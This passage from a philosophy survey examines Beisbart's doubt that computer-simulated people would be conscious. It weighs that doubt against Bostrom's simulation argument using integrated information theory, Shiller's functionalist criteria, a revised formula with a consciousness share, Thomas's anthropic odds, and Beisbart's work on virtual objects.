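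### Godfrey-Smith and integrated information theory

Godfrey-Smith, who does not refer to Beisbart, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He treats substrate independence as a matter of degree and thinks there is not much of it. His bet on electrical oscillations draws on the work of Bruno van Swinderen, who studies flies. Van Swinderen thinks that in their brains and ours, the oscillations make single neurons more or less likely to fire, and the firing in turn changes the oscillations. Godfrey-Smith objects when Chalmers argues from a "perfect" simulation of a brain, because he thinks a simulation can only be more or less similar to the original.

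Chalmers replied in 2024 that the simulation hypothesis does not require perfect simulations of actual people, since human-like ones would be enough. Godfrey-Smith (2024), in *Simulation Scenarios*, answers that he never said otherwise. He was criticising Chalmers's argument that software can be conscious at all, which does start from a perfect simulation. He is right about this, although Chalmers could probably restate the argument for a very good simulation. Godfrey-Smith does not rule out conscious software, and puts the probability that software could have roughly human-like experience at 10 per cent.

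Integrated information theory provides the most detailed comparison of a computer with its target. Under the theory, silicon could be conscious, which is compatible with substrate independence in Beisbart's sense, but consciousness requires a particular causal structure. The theory measures how much a system's effects on itself depend on the whole system by finding the division into parts that loses the least. If some division loses nothing, the system as a whole is not conscious.

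Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe two systems that Findlay and colleagues had analysed, a target and a computer that simulates it. The target has four on-off units. The computer has 117, including a clock, registers that hold the target's current state, and others that hold the rules for its next state. The computer needs eight updates to work out one step of the target. The two systems go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

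According to the theory, the four units form a single whole with a high value for its size. The computer as a whole scores zero and breaks up into 24 small systems with low values. Treating groups of components as larger units does not give the computer the target's structure either. When Marshall and colleagues changed the target, its causal structure changed considerably, but the computer's stayed much the same. They argue that this would also be true of larger computers of the same design, and leave open whether hardware built more like a brain would do better.

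This is very close to Beisbart's comparison with the galaxy, because the computer's structure hardly depends on what it simulates. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* also gives an example of three small networks that each count eight coins before opening a tollbooth gate. All three go through the same overall states in the same order, but their parts affect one another differently. The theory therefore assigns them different causal structures and so different experiences, if any. So matching the order of whole states, which is all Beisbart's mapping does, would not be enough.

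But the 117-unit computer has a register for each of the target's four units, so on Chalmers's account it arguably implements the target's combinatorial-state automaton. The two theories disagree about this machine, and a functionalist can take that as a reason to reject integrated information theory. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses variations on gradual replacement to challenge the theory's verdict about digital computers. *Consciousness*, an article by the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, defends that verdict by pointing out that a computer simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around itself. This comparison only helps if consciousness is like mass, a physical power of the system itself, which functionalists deny.

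### A functionalist's doubts

In *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, Shiller (2023) raises doubts about consciousness in present-day computers without rejecting functionalism. If functionalists allow almost any way of dividing a system into parts, they must count systems that seem very unlikely to be conscious as having the organization of a human brain. Shiller concludes that the parts that play the functional roles must have some kind of integrity, and that a computer might have the right organization in the wrong way.

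Shiller later proposed three requirements for the things that play the roles. They must correspond straightforwardly to material parts of the system, play their roles because of their own internal causal powers, and persist over time. A permanent memory cell for each neuron might meet the first and third requirements. It would probably fail the second, because a cell that stores a neuron's firing rate does nothing with it until the processor fetches it.

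Beisbart makes much the same complaint about registers, but he reaches it by asking how simulations represent their targets. Shiller's version is harder for a functionalist to dismiss, because Shiller gives a reason to restrict what counts as a part. That reason supports some restriction, but not necessarily Shiller's. Chalmers's rule that each component must have its own region already excludes the total-and-difference machine, and a defender of Bostrom could accept that rule while denying that a cell has to do its own arithmetic.

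## What the objection changes in Bostrom's argument, and how it was received

Beisbart concludes that "the simulation argument fails". We can see how much of the argument remains by putting his doubt into Bostrom's formula, which neither he nor Bostrom does.

### A fourth alternative

Let c be the share of simulated people who are conscious. Bostrom's formula in effect sets c at 1. If c is lower, civilizations still produce just as many simulated people, but only the conscious ones belong in the count:

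f = (f_P × f_I × N_I × c) / (f_P × f_I × N_I × c + 1)

If one civilization in ten reaches the posthuman stage, one in ten of those runs ancestor simulations, and each of these runs a million, then there are 10,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and the result depends on c.

| c | Conscious sims for each unsimulated person | f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.91 |
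| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, many civilizations survive and run enormous numbers of ancestor simulations, yet hardly anyone with experiences like ours is a sim, so all three of Bostrom's alternatives are false. His list therefore needs a fourth alternative, that almost no simulated people are conscious.

We could hide the fourth alternative by rewording the others. Harris says we are probably sims unless posthuman civilizations are unable or unwilling to create simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants. A civilization whose computers cannot be conscious is "unable" in this sense. But the word then covers both extinction and a fact about how computers relate to minds, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Bostrom's estimates of computing power help show that a surviving civilization could run the simulations, but not that anyone in them would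 have experiences.

The objection doesn't favour any of Bostrom's three original alternatives. It gives us no reason to expect civilizations to die out or the survivors to lose interest in their ancestors. A historian studying how a plague spreads would get the same results from unconscious sims as from conscious ones, and might have fewer scruples about running the simulation.

The objection even weakens one argument for the second alternative. Harris argues that posthumans will avoid simulating conscious people because they may be sims themselves. The people they simulate would probably run simulations of their own, and so on, until the load overwhelmed the computers at the bottom level or someone at a lower level shut everything off to prevent this. But a civilization that was sure no simulated person is conscious would know from its own experiences that it was not simulated, so it would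 have nothing to fear from simulators.

The formula also shows that Bostrom needs few exceptions. With the numbers above, half of all people with experiences like ours are sims when c is one in 10,000. If each interested civilization ran a billion simulations instead of a million, c could be as low as one in ten million for the same result. So a defender of Bostrom need not show that ordinary computers can be conscious. Beisbart leaves open that hardware wired like a brain might be, and if one simulated person in a thousand ran on such hardware and was conscious, ten people in eleven would be sims. Bostrom similarly argues against Harris in *The Simulation Argument* that most people like us could still be simulated even if only a tiny fraction of posthuman civilizations cared more about creating simulations than about the risk.

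This matters because Beisbart's reasons for considering only all-purpose computers were mostly about convenience. Convenience might explain why most simulators would choose such machines, but the fourth alternative requires nearly all of them to do so.

Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, give a reason to think the exceptions would be hard to build. They suspect that the brain is an analogue device, because the size of a nerve impulse can matter as well as its presence, and neurons influence one another through the electromagnetic fields around them. Existing analogue computers manipulate only a few quantities, such as voltage and frequency. If experience depends on other physical features of the brain, a machine that reproduced it might have to be a literal brain. They base this on panpsychism, the view that properties of consciousness are fundamental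 physical features, like mass or charge, and on a related view about qualities such as colours. Someone who accepts substrate independence, as Beisbart does for the sake of argument, can still expect brain-like electronics to be enough.

### What doubt does to the odds

Nobody knows the value of c. Suppose you accept the other numbers in the example and think there is a 10 per cent chance that all simulated people are conscious and a 90 per cent chance that none are. The simplest way to combine these is to take a weighted average of the first and last rows of the table, which gives 0.1 × 0.9999 + 0.9 × 0, or about 0.1. Your credence that you are a sim drops from near certainty to 10 per cent, which is still high for such a strange hypothesis. To bring it down to one in a million, you would have to be almost certain that c is negligible, and Beisbart does not make so strong a claim.

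Simple averaging ignores a dispute over whether your own existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024) shows how much this dispute matters. In its example, if you are unsimulated, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody relevantly like you is a sim and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 sims for every unsimulated person. The expected number of sims per unsimulated person is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves that, if you have no other relevant evidence, the odds that you are a sim are at least as high as this expected ratio, which here means at least 10 to 1.

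We can check the result by giving each case a weight. The case in which there are sims but you are not one gets a weight of 1. The case in which there are no sims is nine times as likely, so it gets 9. The case in which you are a sim gets 100, since sims outnumber non-sims by 100 to 1. The odds that you are a sim are therefore 100 to 10.

Thomas does not discuss Beisbart, but he counts only conscious beings as simulated people. We can therefore read the no-sims case as one in which the computers run their simulations but nobody in them is conscious. If Beisbart's doubt had a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the odds would still be ten to one in favour of our being sims. With 10,000 simulated people for each unsimulated one, as in the table, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the simulated people are conscious would give the same odds.

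The chance that you are a sim depends heavily on what the 90 per cent means. For Thomas it is the probability that there are no sims *if you are unsimulated*. Once you allow that you might be a sim, the overall probability that there are none falls to 9 in 110, or about 8 per cent. A reader persuaded by Beisbart could object that we learn nothing about registers and neurons by counting people, and insist on 90 per cent overall. The chance of being a sim is then 0.1 × 100/101, or about 10 per cent, which is also the result of simple averaging. Those who think that existing at all is evidence for a more populous world will accept the fall to 8 per cent.

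So even a strong doubt that simulations can be conscious does not make the simulation hypothesis negligible, and on Thomas's reasoning it may hardly lower the odds. Thomas also points out that our evidence could make it likely that we are sims even if conscious simulations were impossible, provided we didn't know that.

### Living brains in a simulated world

The philosopher Barry Dainton offered a way round the objection twelve years before Beisbart made it. According to the abstract of his *Innocence Lost* (2002) in *The Simulation Argument*, there may be a strong likelihood that we are living simulated lives even if computers cannot sustain consciousness. The most familiar example is the film *The Matrix*, where a computer feeds a simulated world to living human brains. These brains would be conscious for the same reason ours are, and the computer would only have to simulate their surroundings.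 These people would not be sims in the strict sense, because they would not exist only as part of a simulation, but they would still be wrong about where they were.

Beisbart's objection does not apply to living brains, but neither does Bostrom's arithmetic. A planet-sized computer might run the mental history of humankind in a fraction of a second, whereas a living brain takes decades to experience decades of life, and each life needs its own brain. If only one civilization in a hundred both reaches the posthuman stage and takes an interest, each interested civilization would have to maintain 100 times as many brains as the average civilization has people, just for these brains to equal the number of unsimulated people. With Bostrom's figure of 100 billion people, that is ten trillion brains.

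Summers and Arvan doubt that posthumans would want to do this. People who enter virtual worlds for fun mostly choose magic and heroics, not dull jobs and illness, and they can leave when they get bored. A civilization that survived that long would probably also have made too much moral progress to imprison vast numbers of people in a simulation. These are guesses about the motives of beings we know nothing about, and Summers and Arvan admit that some posthumans might want to experience their ancestors' lives. But without easily made copies, Dainton's conclusion depends much more on such motives than Bostrom's does.

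### Computers unlike ours

A defender of Bostrom might also object that Beisbart's evidence comes from the computers we know, with their registers and stored programs. If we are sims, the computer that runs us belongs to another world, whose physics may be different. Bostrom says in his 2025 FAQ that the physics there might allow vastly more powerful computers. *We are probably not Sims* (2020) argues that no computer in our universe could simulate a similar cosmos in fine detail, so a simulating universe would have to differ substantially from ours in size and information content. Perhaps its general-purpose computers are also much more like brains than ours are.

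This is possible, but it doesn't repair the argument. Bostrom's answer to an older objection, that his argument undermines itself, shows why. He supports his claims about future computers with observations of our world. If we are sims, those observations may be evidence only about a simulated world, and then we seem to have none about what real computers can do.

Bostrom replies that one of his three alternatives is true whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, the third is true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is sound, the usual reasoning applies, and probably at least one of the three is true.

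Beisbart's objection affects the second possibility, that we are not sims. In that case, the relevant computers are those that civilizations could build in our own universe, and our evidence about them includes how they work. If Beisbart is right that simulating a brain does not make such computers conscious, our descendants could run billions of ancestor simulations without producing any experiences, and all three of Bostrom's alternatives could be false. Computers in another universe don't change this conclusion, because we have assumed that nobody is simulating us.

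Computers unlike ours help to explain how we *could* be sims. But Bostrom means his argument to give us empirical reasons for accepting his three alternatives, and he insists in the FAQ that it isn't the kind of sceptical argument that merely describes a deception we can't rule out. An appeal to machines in an unknown universe, running on unknown physics, provides no empirical reasons.

A defender can still argue, more modestly, that our own descendants may build all-purpose computers quite unlike those of 2014. Bostrom's second possibility covers such computers. But the defender has to say which designs would have the right structure and why posthumans would choose them for at least a small share of their simulations.

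### A footnote and some silence

No one seems to have published a full reply to Beisbart's paper. Harris mentions it only in a footnote, and neither Thomas nor Summers and Arvan cite it.

Summers and Arvan quote Bostrom's formula and then attack substrate independence, so a reader who rejects panpsychism may feel free to ignore them. Beisbart's objection would have given them a second argument that works even if substrate independence is true. *We are probably not Sims* also attacks substrate independence, arguing that a soul, or any other non-reductionist explanation of consciousness, could undermine it. A defender of Bostrom can answer both papers without discussing what the hardware does.

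Bostrom's annotated list of the literature does not include Beisbart's paper, and none of the 19 questions in his 2025 FAQ is about whether sims would be conscious. In the FAQ, however, Bostrom suggests that simulators interested in a few famous individuals might simulate only them in detail and use less computation for the extras, who would not be conscious. He therefore accepts that c could be below 1. But his extras lack experiences because the simulators left out detail, whereas Beisbart doubts that even a full and accurate simulation of the brain would be enough for consciousness.

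The silence may be partly because Beisbart took an unusual approach to the subject. In a note to the 2014 paper, he says that, as far as he knows, nobody had yet discussed the simulation argument from the perspective of the philosophy of computer simulation. His later work stays closer to that field.

### The virtual cat and the simulated galaxy

Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, imagines a girl called Tina who asks for a cat. Her parents give her a headset that shows a cat walking around a dining room. She can pet it by pressing a switch, and it purrs. Most people would say that Tina has no cat of any kind. Chalmers holds that she has a virtual cat, and that this is a real object, roughly a data structure that exists because of physical processes in the computer. One of his arguments is that something causes what Tina sees, and that the cause is a digital object.

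Beisbart replies that Tina's father, who helps scientists run simulations, would then be dealing with real digital galaxies every day. A cosmologist's simulation has no headset and usually doesn't let anyone intervene while it runs, but Beisbart argues that neither difference affects Chalmers's reasoning. It is also unclear where to stop, since a program that searches for the roots of an equation, the values that solve it, is physically much like a simulation, so perhaps there are virtual roots as well. Beisbart thinks this is too many objects. Using his 2014 account of models, he says that the cat and the galaxy are parts of fictional models, imagined systems that the computer helps us describe.

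Part of his case applies the 2014 argument about shared hardware to the cat. No processor is reserved for the cat, so we can't identify anything in the machine as the cat. The reply about permanent memory cells can be made here too.

In another of Beisbart's examples, a program estimates an area by picking points at random and counting how many fall inside it. One could describe this as a simulation of somebody throwing pebbles, but people usually don't. Beisbart asks whether the program creates virtual pebbles. He says that if the answer depends on how users think of the program, then the existence of the virtual pebbles does too, which would be weird.

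He doesn't apply this example to consciousness, but it strengthens his 2014 argument. If a run counts as a simulation of a brain partly because of how people interpret it, it is hard to see how a machine could be conscious *because* it simulates a brain. Its users' opinions would help determine whether the machine had experiences. A defender of Bostrom would do better to drop the word "simulation" from the premise and appeal to the machine's causal structure, as Chalmers does in his account of implementation.

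Beisbart's point about the cat does not carry over so easily to simulated people. If a computer simulating a brain had experiences, those experiences would be real even if the body and the dining room were fictional. Calling the simulated person merely part of a fictional model assumes that there are no such experiences, which is the point in dispute. Beisbart himself notes that we know mental states exist, whereas the existence of virtual objects is controversial.

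In *The Virtual as the Digital*, Chalmers (2020) replies to seven commentaries. He answers Beisbart and several others by clarifying what he means by digital objects and data structures. They disagree about what Tina's cat is, so even if Chalmers is right, that would not show that a computer simulating Tina's brain was conscious.

In *Do Computer Simulations Include Digital Artifacts?*, Beisbart (2024) asks which objects, if any, a simulation gives rise to, both at a fundamental level and at a higher one. Scientists describe simulated particles as attracting one another, cells as interacting and agents as communicating. Beisbart casts doubt on the view that such simulated things are real digital artifacts. His question also bears on the 2014 paper, which lacks a test for natural components. Knowing which objects exist in a running computer would help to decide whether a memory cell that holds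 a neuron's firing rate is a natural component.
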